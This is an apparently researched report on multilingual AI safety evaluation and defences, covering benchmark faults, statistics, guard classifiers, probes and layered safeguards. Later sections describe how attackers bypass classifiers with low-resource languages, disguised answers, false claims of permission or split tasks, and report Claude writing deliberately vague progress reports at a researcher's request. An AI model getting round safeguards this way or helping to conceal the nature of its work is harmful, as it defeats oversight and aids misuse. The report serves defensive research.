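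Building a test set from local rules makes it harder to compare languages. If a classifier does worse in Turkish than in French, the Turkish rules may be harder to apply. Zhao and colleagues also caution that a good score is not evidence that a company meets its legal obligations. None of the 14 languages in the first version is low-resource by the Common Crawl measure, perhaps because countries with AI regulations tend to have widely written languages.

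The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark began as a contest that ran from March 20 to April 19, 2026. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, and Zindi, a data science competition platform, invited people to make language models misbehave in African languages. The 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks, and 4,216 of them (about one in ten) made it into the final set, according to *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!*, posted for Zindi by meganomaly (2026).

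The organisers first removed incomplete entries, then used software that compares meanings across languages to find copies and near-copies. Two language models scored each remaining attack on a 20-point scale, and Claude Sonnet settled disagreements. Finally, an attack had to work consistently when the organisers repeated it on the target model.

The set covers 18 African languages, but very unevenly. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* gives the shares of the eight largest, led by Swahili with 33.4% and Hausa with 21.6%. These eight account for 95% of the tests, which leaves only about 210 for the other ten languages and any mixed-language tests outside the eight. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* counts only the largest eight. It dates the release to July 29, 2026, and notes that the organisers published no results for individual models.

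Because the set keeps only attacks that worked, the models in the contest would fail nearly all the tests aimed at them. Their failure rate on it therefore doesn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use, and comparing them with a model that was not in the contest would be unfair. The set is more useful for comparing new models with each other, or for finding which attacks still work on a repaired model.

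### Faults that distort the results

**Translation software can refuse or soften unsafe text.** Mustafa and Wu describe how ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content for SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English, and sometimes altered unsafe answers. The builders switched to Baidu Translate, but they still had to drop the category of sensitive topics because Chinese and English answers to political questions differed systematically. Chua and colleagues found that most standard translation models either cleaned up abusive text or misread local slang.

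If translation makes a forbidden request harmless but the request keeps its original label, the test results become misleading. A classifier that correctly allows the request is scored as missing a violation, which makes it look worse than it is. An assistant model that answers the request is scored as safe because its answer is harmless, which makes the model look safer than it is.

The reliability of automatic checks of meaning depends on how well the software handles each language. Chua and colleagues used an embedding model to compare Singlish texts with their translations. Translations that experts had approved scored 72.9 out of 100 for similarity in Malay and 66.6 in Chinese, but only 30.8 in Tamil. The Tamil score is probably low because the embedding model matches Tamil with Singlish poorly, not because the translations were much worse. A single pass mark for every language would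 therefore reject good Tamil translations and might accept bad Malay ones.

**Imported harm categories.** Even a perfect translation can't add a harm that was missing from the English source. Mustafa and Wu give the example of IndoSafety, which added seven categories for Indonesia, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the national philosophy. None of the seven appears in the standard American lists. CultureGuard, a guard model and data set, adapts English examples by replacing details such as the US Social Security number with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but keeps the original categories. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) is more thorough, with 25 harm subcategories for each country based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws.

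Local categories raise the question of whose view of harm should count. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) evaluates answers to 5,799 questions from both a government's point of view and its opposition's. An answer that one side considers safe may be unacceptable to the other, and careful labelling will not settle that disagreement.

**Labels copied to translations.** Builders often label only the original text and copy the label to every translation, as Chua and colleagues did. This saves a lot of work but assumes that each translation is as harmful as the original. Lemofouet and colleagues cite research showing that requests combining several harms often change meaning in translation. Translation can also make harmless text seem harmful. Singlish speakers use a phrase about jumping onto train tracks to express frustration, and most of the systems in the RabakBench test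 mistook it for a serious sign of self-harm. A literal translation could make the same complaint read like a real emergency.

Labels can be uncertain even without translation. One of AraSafe's experts marked a question about treating a broken bone as safe, while the other marked it as harmful because the answer would be medical advice from a non-expert. They agreed on 97% of prompts overall, but agreement is easy when 90% of the prompts are harmless. Two people who each marked 90% as harmless at random would agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

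κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa here is (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.83, which is still good on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The three models that labelled RabakBench had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 with the human experts, measured on only 50 texts.

Clear labels may matter as much as the amount of text in a language. Mustafa and Wu report on a hate-speech detection competition in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of north-eastern India, than in English (F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). Bodo had the least text of the four languages, but its annotators agreed with each other far more often than the English annotators.

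**Leakage between training and testing.** A test loses its value if the system was trained on its questions, and public test sets are especially at risk. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) takes all its multilingual training questions from XSafety, so XSafety can no longer fairly test the resulting models. Translation makes leakage harder to spot, because a program that looks for identical sentences won't match a Hindi test item with its English original in the training data. Builders can prevent some of this by dividing the English items into training and test groups before translating, so that all versions of an item stay in the same group.

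A milder form of leakage occurs when a guard model's developer also builds the test. Zhao and colleagues trained their own guard on one part of ML-Bench and tested it on another. It outperformed the other guards by a wide margin on the basic prompts, but its average lead on six older test sets was smaller. The ML-Bench test items weren't in its training data, but it had already learned the benchmark's rules and prompt style.

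Guard models can also affect what goes into a test. Ning and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the guard whose scores fell so sharply outside English, to pick harmful texts from web data for the native part of LinguaSafe. Harmful texts that neither model flagged probably never entered the set, so the filter could have removed the examples that would best show what guard models fail to detect in Hungarian or Malay.

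Every prompt in MultiJail is harmful and every test in the African set is an attack, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. Ning and colleagues avoid this by grading items on four levels of severity, the lowest of which consists of harmless prompts that sound risky. The Arabic set with two viewpoints also includes harmless requests with sensitive words. AraSafe has far more harmless prompts than either of these sets, but most are about everyday subjects, so they are better for measuring false alarms in ordinary use than false alarms on risky-sounding questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

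### What a review of 37 test sets found

Mustafa and Wu looked for such faults in 27 safety test sets and 10 test sets for general language ability, all from 2019 to 2026. They included the general sets because the builders often had better methods for collecting native text. Eight of the 37 sets consist entirely of native text, two entirely of translations and two entirely of synthetic text. The other 25 combine sources, so a label such as "translated" or "native" rarely describes a whole set.

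Mustafa scored each set from 0 to 2 on nine dimensions, for a maximum of 18. The table gives the averages for the 27 safety sets.

| Group | Dimension | Average out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic authenticity | Native text | 1.07 |
| | Dialects and code-switching | 0.44 |
| | Response to a shortage of text | 1.33 |
| Cultural grounding | Cultural adaptation | 0.96 |
| | Local harm categories | 0.81 |
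| | Involvement of the language community | 0.78 |
| Transparency and use | Results by language | 1.44 |
| | Measurement of false alarms and needless refusals | 0.93 |
| | Relevance to real services | 0.78 |

Total scores ranged from 3 for SALAD-Bench, which is only in English, to 14 for RabakBench and RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages. LinguaSafe scored 11, and MultiJail and AraSafe each scored 8. Dialects and code-switching had the lowest average score by far. Community involvement tied for second lowest, although Mustafa and Wu leave it out of their list of weak points. Only five safety sets systematically measured false alarms or needless refusals, and only one had been used in a real service.

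To test the scoring, Wu independently scored 12 of the sets from summaries of the evidence. The two raters gave the same score in 51% of cases and were within one point of each other in 92%. With only three possible scores, being within one point is not demanding. Their kappa was 0.43, which counts as moderate. They used a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

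A kappa of 0.43 means that their squared differences were 57% as large as chance would produce. They went back to the papers to settle 48 disagreements and changed 18 of the original scores. They then tightened the definitions of the four least reliable dimensions and rescored the whole collection. Nobody has measured agreement under the new definitions.

Agreement varied widely between dimensions, from 0.71 for local harm categories to 0.21 for native text and for dialects, and 0.18 for relevance to real services. This makes the lack of local harm categories the best-supported of the weaknesses. The lack of dialect coverage is probably real too, since the average is so low, but its exact size is uncertain.

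All seven sets that scored zero for reporting by language contain only one language, so they have nothing to break down. Without them, the average score for this item is 1.95, which means that builders of multilingual sets nearly always publish results by language. AraSafe's zero for measuring false alarms seems harsh, since 90% of the set is harmless and its builders report precision. Mustafa and Wu advise against using the totals as a ranking.

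Mustafa and Wu recommend that builders include some native text in every language, report results by language, develop harm categories with local communities, measure false alarms, cover dialects and mixed language, and test under realistic conditions. These are sensible aims, though Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that no one has shown that better test sets lead to safer services. Some also take a lot of labor or money. More than 20 institutions worked on AfriHate, which has about 75,000 items in 15 African languages, and RTP-LX paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts.

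*Minionese*, a newer test set, covers 18 languages and tests ordinary translation, code-switching, transliteration and translationese (the stilted wording that translation often produces) as separate conditions. This should make it easier to tell whether a failure comes from the language itself or from how someone wrote the request.

### How much can 315 prompts show?

Even a flawless test set gives uncertain results if it is small. When a system gives unsafe answers to a share *p* of *n* prompts, the 95% interval for its true bypass rate is roughly

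*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If 5% of MultiJail's 315 prompts bypass a classifier, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/315), or 2.4 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.6% and 7.4%. Halving the margin requires four times as many prompts, and reducing it to one point would require about 1,800.

A difference between two languages is less certain still, because both rates are uncertain. If two languages had separate sets of 315 prompts, rates of 5% and 8% would be too close to tell apart, and 5% and 9% would only just be distinguishable. Translated sets have an advantage here, because researchers can compare the languages one prompt at a time. Suppose that a model gives these results in languages A and B (the numbers are invented):

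| | Unsafe in B | Safe in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in A | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Safe in A | 16 | 283 | 299 |
| Total | 28 | 287 | 315 |

The rates are 5.1% and 8.9%, a difference of 3.8 points. Treated as separate samples, they have a margin of 4.0 points, so the difference could be chance. But 12 prompts were unsafe in both languages and 283 were safe in both, and these reveal nothing about which language is safer. Only the 20 prompts with different results matter. If *b* of the prompts were unsafe only in A and *c* only in B, the margin is

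1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

With *b* = 4 and *c* = 16, the margin is 2.8 points, which is smaller than the difference, so B does appear to be less safe. Researchers can do this calculation only if they have the result for each prompt, so builders and testers should publish those results as well as the totals.

The simple formula is unreliable when failures are very rare. Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to two of the 315 English prompts (0.63%), and for that result the formula gives a range that extends below zero. The Wilson interval, which works better for small counts, runs from 0.2% to 2.3%. ChatGPT's average rate in the other nine languages was 10.2%, or 16 times the English rate. The gap is real, but the ratio is very uncertain, because it would be only about four if the true English rate were 2.3%.

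Breaking a small set into categories makes its results even less precise. In a test by Gaikwad, Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to six of 25 Swahili prompts in one category, or 24%, with a confidence interval from 11.5% to 43.4%. Results for the ten smallest languages in the African set are also imprecise, because those languages average at most about 20 tests each.

Comparing many languages also produces false differences. Ten languages make 45 pairs, and even if a model were equally safe in all of them, about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 95% level. A claim that a model is weakest in Javanese needs stronger evidence if the researchers picked out Javanese after seeing the results than if they suspected it beforehand.

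Asking each of 315 prompts ten times shows more precisely how a model handles those prompts, but they remain a small sample of what people might ask. None of these margins includes mistakes in translation or labelling. If 12% of the Bengali items in a test contain errors, as in LinguaSafe's sample, a three-point gap between Bengali and English could come entirely from the translation, however many prompts the test has.

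## Which defences work across languages and disguises, and what do they cost?

The best-supported defence is training a classifier on forbidden and permitted examples in many languages, and it works better alongside checks that fail for different reasons. Even so, one recent guard model trained on 46 languages flagged about two thirds of the harmless requests in the Indic part of a multilingual test. Normalisation undoes many disguises and separate thresholds correct for shifted scores, but neither helps a classifier that handles a language poorly. The other defences are meant to improve the classifier's understanding of the language or work around that weakness.

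### Translating into English before classifying

A service with a good English classifier can translate each message into English and classify the translation. This requires no labelled data in the original language. Researchers at Meta tested this in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), using comments in 17 languages that people had written and labelled as toxic or not. They used AUC to compare the best combination of translator and English classifier with the best classifier that read the original text.

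Translating text before classifying it gave better results in 13 of 16 languages where the other classifiers had been trained on a different kind of text. Where a classifier had been trained on matching data in the same language, translation did better in only three of seven. The researchers picked the best combinations after seeing the results, which probably favoured translation because it had more combinations to choose from. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when the same classifier was applied to both the original and the translated text.

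The advantage of translation grew with the quality of the translation and the amount of web text in the language, so translation helps least in the languages where it is most needed. The researchers measured the amount of web text using a collection with 428 million documents in German and 280,000 in Amharic. Upadhayay and Behzadan's translating guard, X-Guard, aims for very broad coverage and was right on about 70% of 65,000 test items in 132 languages.

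Some language models refuse to translate toxic text. A service that uses one as a translator has to decide what to do with the untranslated messages, and treating them as harmless would let through some of the worst ones. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 on translation removed the refusals in the samples that people checked, but it could make toxicity harder to detect in low-resource languages.

Toxic comments may be an unusually hard test, since insults depend on tone and slang that translators tend to lose. A request for help with fraud would probably keep its meaning better in translation, though the Meta study did not test such requests. Translation also adds compute, since the open translators in the study had 3.3 to 8 billion parameters, several times as many as a small guard model. It delays replies too, because the assistant model can't safely start replying until the translation is finished.

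### HaloGuard: both labels in every language

Developers can avoid that delay by translating the training data instead. *HaloGuard 1.0*, from Astroware, is the most detailed public account of what can go wrong. Astroware's early classifiers missed many more forbidden requests in translation than in English, so the company added translations of its forbidden examples, but not its harmless ones, to the training data. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence.

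Astroware's remedy was to include both forbidden and harmless prompts in each of 46 languages. It first wrote a detailed policy with 2,940 subcategories, then used language models to write forbidden English prompts for the harmful ones. For each of these subcategories, it paired the forbidden prompts with harmless ones that covered the same topic and shared much of the vocabulary but had a different purpose. For arson, a forbidden prompt might ask for help starting a fire, while its harmless partner asks how investigators establish what started one. Both might mention accelerants, so the classifier can't tell them apart by that word alone. Astroware then translated both prompts in each pair.

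The collection has 1.26 million prompts. About 35% are forbidden, 48% are harmless but close to something forbidden, and 17% are ordinary requests. All versions of a prompt, including its partner and translations, go into the same part of the data so that they don't appear in both training and testing.

Astroware used three checks to keep bad translations out of the training data.

| Fault | How the check works | What Astroware found |
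|---|---|---|
| The translator refused, in the target language | An embedding model compares the text with 16 standard refusals and rejects it if the similarity is above 0.72 | Refusals scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations 0.40 to 0.61 |
| The translation is garbled | Software rejects texts of eight or more words if fewer than 40% of the words are distinct, or if any two-word sequence repeats four or more times | One translator produced repetitive text in over 27% of its Yoruba output |
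| The translation softened a forbidden request | A second language model compares it with the English original | The model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations in a pilot |

The first check exists because a search for English refusal phrases missed a Swahili refusal, which then entered the data with a "harmless" label. The second passed a trial in five languages, where it caught every garbled text and rejected no good ones in Tamil, Czech or Greek.

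The third check failed in Amharic, where it rejected 97% of good translations. Human reviewers found the 30 translations accurate, and the translations also passed the refusal check, so the comparison model apparently couldn't judge Amharic well enough. Astroware reasonably turned the third check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. However, softened requests in these languages can now enter the training data with a "forbidden" label, which would teach the classifier to flag mild requests. The pilot was also small and covered only Amharic.

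On seven mainly English test sets, the 0.8-billion-parameter HaloGuard had an average F1 of 90.9 and the 4-billion version about 92, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other guard models. The HaloGuard report's abstract and one of its tables give the larger version a false alarm rate of 3.5% and a miss rate of 9.6%, but another table gives 4.7% and 7.7%. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one is fewer false alarms if the first pair of figures is right, and fewer misses if the second is.

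Astroware also reviewed 1,420 of its classifier's errors and concluded that the test set's label was wrong in 51% of them. Correcting those labels reduced the smaller model's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Some corrections are hard to dispute (one test set had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful), but Astroware judged the labels by its own policy.

The multilingual results are much more mixed. All figures are percentages.

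| Language group | False alarms, 0.8B | Misses, 0.8B | False alarms, 4B | Misses, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5 | 1.4 | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| Arabic-script | 22.9 | 2.0 | 17.8 | 2.6 |
| European and Semitic | 16.2 | 1.0 | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| Indic | 68.5 | 5.8 | 60.7 | 9.3 |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7 | 8.7 | 52.6 | 12.0 |
| Average | 23.9 | 1.9 | 19.2 | 2.5 |

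In its commentary, Astroware compares these false alarm rates with English rates of 4.3% and 2.4%, and concludes that every other group does much worse. But the English rates in the table are 22.1% and 16.1%. Compared with those, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script text does about as well as English, European text does better, and only the Indic and Southeast Asian groups do far worse. This test seems to be harder for every language, so false alarm rates in everyday traffic should be lower.

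The two bad rows, Indic and Southeast Asian, may each cover only one language. Astroware presents the table as an internal test, separate from its results on PolyGuardPrompts, a public test set in 17 languages. But both sets of results probably come from the same test, because the overall F1 scores (86.1 and 88.0) are the same and weighting each group by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts reproduces the table's averages to within rounding. PolyGuardPrompts has one Indic language, Hindi, and one Southeast Asian language, Thai. The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data.

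Balanced data seems to have removed most of the bias against Chinese script, but the cause of the remaining false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages is unknown. Astroware attributes them to a shortage of forbidden examples in those languages. But by its own figures, forbidden prompts make up a larger share of the Indic (28.7%) and Southeast Asian (30.1%) training data than of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%), where the classifier did far better. A shortage would also be more likely to cause misses than false alarms.

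HaloGuard checks only requests. Each of its translations is in a single language, so it only partly covers messages that mix languages. Training took fairly little compute, at eight hours on two high-end GPUs for the smaller version and 31 hours for the larger. Producing and checking the data took the most resources.

A service with good local data can train a classifier with much less computation. Tan and colleagues trained a version of their Singaporean classifier in a minute on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on the same task took 16 hours on a GPU. The small classifier had an F1 of 85.8 on RabakBench's Singlish texts, compared with 89.8 for Llama Guard. Random typing errors and changes of case lowered the finished classifier's score by 1.5 points, compared with 11.8 for OpenAI's moderation service.

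### Training in a few languages to cover many

Nobody has labelled safety data for most languages, so developers would like a classifier to apply what it learns in one language to others. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training in 13. They translated MultiJail into all 100 and had XLM-R, a multilingual language model, turn each sentence into a list of numbers. They averaged these for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. Then they chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster and trained on a translated English safety data set. (Their 13 "high-resource" languages include Swahili, which most researchers class as low-resource.)

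The larger CREST model, with about half a billion parameters, had an average F1 of 86.3 in English over six test sets. In 11 low-resource languages absent from its safety training, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese). Bansal and Mishra also tested whether training on related languages helps more than training on unrelated ones. They trained separate models on Hindi, on Chinese and on both, then tested each in six languages from each cluster.

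| Training language | F1, Indic languages | F1, East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Training on a related language helped more in both clusters, by 3.6 points in one but by less than a point in the other. Models trained on two languages beat those trained on one everywhere, perhaps partly because they had more data. Training data in the target language made surprisingly little difference. In Sindhi, a model trained on Sindhi scored 85.6 and a model trained on Hindi scored 86.1.

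These results are less impressive than they look, partly because several of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts, so a classifier that flags too much scores well on them. JBB-Behaviors is a harder test because it pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on similar subjects. CREST scored between 68.6 and 77.9 on it in the 11 unseen languages, while a classifier that flagged every item in a balanced set would score about 67. The non-English versions of all six sets are also machine translations, like the training data. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of naturally collected text, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, while DuoGuard, a model of similar size, scored 76.6.

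NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, which Abdullahi and colleagues tested on African languages under the name CultureGuard, provides a second test of transfer. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, adapted local references in English safety data for each culture and translated everything into eight languages. They then translated it back, had an English guard model label the result, and dropped any item whose label had changed. In their example, "How do I pick a lock?" came back from Hindi as "How do I open the lock?", which the guard model labelled safe instead of unsafe. This filter needs no model that understands Hindi, so it avoids the failure that Astroware had in Amharic, but it also discards good translations when only the back-translation is wrong.

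The finished model averaged an F1 of 84.2 over eight tests in nine languages. NVIDIA's earlier model, which had the same base but was trained only on English safety data, averaged 64.2. Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version on two sets of requests, both in 17 languages.

| Training languages | F1, CultureGuard test | F1, PolyGuardPrompts |
|---|---|---|
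| 2 (English, Hindi) | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 (adding Arabic, Japanese) | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Most of the gain came from the third and fourth languages. These averages include the training languages, so they don't isolate performance on unseen languages. The unseen languages were also mostly well-resourced, such as Italian, Korean and Russian. On UbuntuGuard, with both the conversation and the rules in an African language, Nemotron Safety Guard scored about the same as a classifier that flags everything, so transfer probably works well only in languages the base model already handles.

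### Larger classifiers and classifiers that reason first

A larger classifier usually understands more languages, but a small one trained for the task can match it. Joshi and colleagues gave general-purpose language models the same written policy as their 8-billion-parameter guard. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 84.6 on requests, and the guard scored 85.2. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on which they built the guard scored 77.6 without the extra training. The comparison somewhat favoured the guard, because its training and test data came from the same process.

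Some models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Joshi and colleagues tested six models with this mode on and off. In all six, reasoning raised F1 on requests (by 0.9 to 4.0 points) and lowered it on answers (by 1.1 to 6.1 points). The researchers don't explain the difference. Reasoning also makes every check slower, so a service would have little reason to use it on answers, though it might be worthwhile for a small number of doubtful requests.

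Translation can also narrow the gap between conventional trained classifiers and large language models. In *Translate, then Detect*, the conventional classifiers judged translated comments better than large language models did in six of seven low-resource languages, and they are far smaller and cheaper to run. But general-purpose models can beat specialised guards when the policy is unfamiliar, as they did in the African tests, so neither design is best for every service.

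### Checking the answer as well as the request

Checking the assistant model's answers as well as the requests gives the service a second chance to catch forbidden content, and the answer is sometimes easier to classify. For example, a forbidden request in Yoruba might get past the first classifier but draw a reply in plain English, which the second classifier can check. The second classifier may fail for the same reason as the first if the reply is also in Yoruba.

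Anthropic has published the most thorough tests of such a system. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Software then translated and rephrased the examples, applied known disguises, and combined these changes. The classifiers generally caught more attacks when Anthropic used more kinds of change, and larger classifiers also did better. After every token, the answer classifier updates its estimate of whether the finished answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if this score passes a threshold.

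Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype that protected information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then replayed a sample of those attacks against different combinations of safeguards.

| Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| The assistant model's own safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
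| Safety training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The answer check stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past everything else, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which few companies could accept. An improved version that covered only chemical weapons cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. Compared with the assistant model alone, it refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic and cost 23.7% more to run. With the prototype's broader policy, the improved method had a false alarm rate of about 1.74%, so the rate depends heavily on how much a policy forbids.

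An answer check also has to stop the answer in time. During the public test, a software bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the attacker after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Attackers later found ways to disguise answers so that a classifier couldn't understand them without seeing the request. In response, Cunningham and colleagues built the classifier that reads the request and answer together, then reduced the computation it needed in two further steps. "Serious weaknesses" here means attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

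| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe first, then a stronger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

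The saving in computing is large and well established. The fall in refusals is smaller than the usual comparison with 0.38% suggests, because Anthropic's newer version of the original design refused only 0.073%. The evidence that the last design is robust is also weaker than the table implies. At the first design's rate, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck.

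Both papers show that a company can train on translated and disguised text without refusing much ordinary traffic. But neither separates its main results by language, so they don't show how well the protection works in Swahili or Tamil.

### Reading the assistant model's internal state

The probe in the last row of the table is a very small classifier that reads the assistant model's activations instead of the text. At each token, it computes

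p(harmful) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* a list of learned weights, *b* a constant and σ the function that turns any number into a probability. The weights do the same job as the harmfulness direction that Aziz and colleagues studied. The difference is that Anthropic learned them from labelled conversations and used every layer of the model.

A probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the assistant model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd token would not stop an answer. On about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier built from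 Claude Haiku 4.5, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The final system runs the probe on all traffic, sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier, and then combines the two scores.

Probes look promising for multilingual services because they use the assistant model's own activations, which removes two causes of the gap, a smaller model and a different tokeniser. But they work only if those activations contain a usable signal. Aziz and colleagues found one in low-resource languages, while Oppong and colleagues found hardly any signal. A probe trained mainly on English would therefore need testing in each language, and probably a separate threshold for each. Developers must also retrain the probe for every new assistant model, and customers who can't see a model's activations can't build one.

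### Reviewing accounts over time

A classifier that misses most forbidden requests in a language may still catch the person sending them. If it catches 30% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in ten requests is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Reviewing users whose requests are flagged is most useful against people who are searching for a weakness. The attackers in Anthropic's test of its first design made about 53,000 attempts for every serious weakness they found, which would give a service plenty of time to notice them. Review is much less useful against someone who already knows a working method, or who writes in a language where the first try succeeds without being flagged.

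Reviewers can also use slower methods than a live check can. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes splitting long conversations into overlapping sections and flagging the whole conversation if any section scores as unsafe. This finds requests hidden deep in a long text, but 10,000 tokens take about four passes, and each pass adds another chance of a false alarm.

False alarms also accumulate over an account's history. Suppose a service reviews any account with at least three flags in 100 messages, and a user sends 100 messages, all of them permitted. The chance of a review is about 8% if the classifier's false alarm rate is 1%, and 88% if the rate is 5%. If the rate is 1% in English and 5% in Hindi, most Hindi speakers who send that many messages would come under review. A service that counts flags therefore needs to allow for the false alarm rate in each language.

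### What several layers add up to

Companies usually rely on several layers because each one catches some of what the others miss. Suppose that three layers miss 30%, 40% and 20% of forbidden requests. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, or 2.4%

If the same requests get past all three layers, as many as 20% can get through. That is the miss rate of the best layer alone, so the other two would add no protection.

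If the layers are all weak in the same language, the result moves towards the second case, even when nothing else connects the layers. In this invented example, a fifth of forbidden requests are in language B, which all three layers handle badly. Within each language, the layers fail independently of each other.

| | Share of forbidden requests | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Third layer misses | All three miss |
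|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 80% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 0.6% |
| Language B | 20% | 70% | 80% | 60% | 33.6% |
| Both together | 100% | 30% | 40% | 20% | 7.2% |

The miss rates in the bottom row are the same as before, but three times as many requests get through, and 93% of them are in language B. A company that multiplied its overall miss rates would expect 2.4% of requests to get through. An attacker who noticed the weakness would write only in language B and succeed a third of the time.

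In practice, layers of defence are likely to share weaknesses because most of them start from English safety data. Developers often extend that data with the same translation software and build on the same few base models. For instance, HaloGuard and Qwen3Guard both come from the Qwen family, so a service might gain little from running both in a language that Qwen models handle poorly.

Layers that work in different ways should share fewer failures. Cunningham and colleagues scored the same attacks with three of their classifiers, a probe and two text classifiers. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though all three had learned from similar data. The attacks targeted a weapons policy,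 and nobody has repeated the comparison language by language. A company can measure the overlap by running the same forbidden requests through every layer, in each language it serves, and counting those that all the layers miss.

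## Who is harmed by missed requests and by false alarms?

An attacker could search for a language in which every layer of defence is weak, but there is little public evidence that anyone has. Harm to ordinary speakers of languages that classifiers cover poorly is better documented, although much of that evidence comes from social media and hate-speech tests rather than chatbots.

### Real cases of deliberate misuse

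The bypass rates in earlier sections come from researchers' test requests. AI companies' threat reports describe real users, and in several cases another language appears only because the user speaks it or wants a translation. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups had tried to develop malware with ChatGPT. The models refused clearly malicious requests, according to IT Brew (2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing and malware. Russian and Chinese were presumably these users' working languages. In OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a network linked to Russia used ChatGPT to translate and write social media posts.

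Attackers who disguise a request seem more likely to disguise its purpose than its language. Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected logs of prompts that attackers had left on computers and found no sophisticated encoding. Most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Others described the work as part of a hacking contest or divided it into parts that looked harmless. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports that users also posed as students in such contests. A classifier that understood every language would still have trouble with these requests, because the wording is ordinary and only the claim is false.

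One attacker in the Talos collection did mix languages. The instruction file for a credential-stealing project had headings and agent instructions in English and the operator's notes in French. This looks like the ordinary habit of a bilingual programmer, and Talos used it as a clue to the operator's background.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a clearer case of using language for evasion. A lab obtained some of Claude's hidden reasoning by presenting the task as translation into various languages, and it wanted the text to train its own model. This broke Anthropic's rules, but it is a different kind of harm from help with fraud or a weapon.

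Two biology cases in the same document are more ambiguous. In one, a researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what some of the substances were. The work went ahead largely unhindered, but the vague wording may have made no difference, because Anthropic had designed its classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, not to stop research on new compounds. In the other, the classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The people running the platform behind the request didn't need to disguise it, because they could arrange for another supplier's more permissive models to handle whatever Claude would refuse, and they did so.

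Official assessments add little about language. In a post on the biology safeguards of its Fable 5 model, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment as evidence that sophisticated actors with harmful aims exist. The company's concern in that post is dangerous work disguised as ordinary research.

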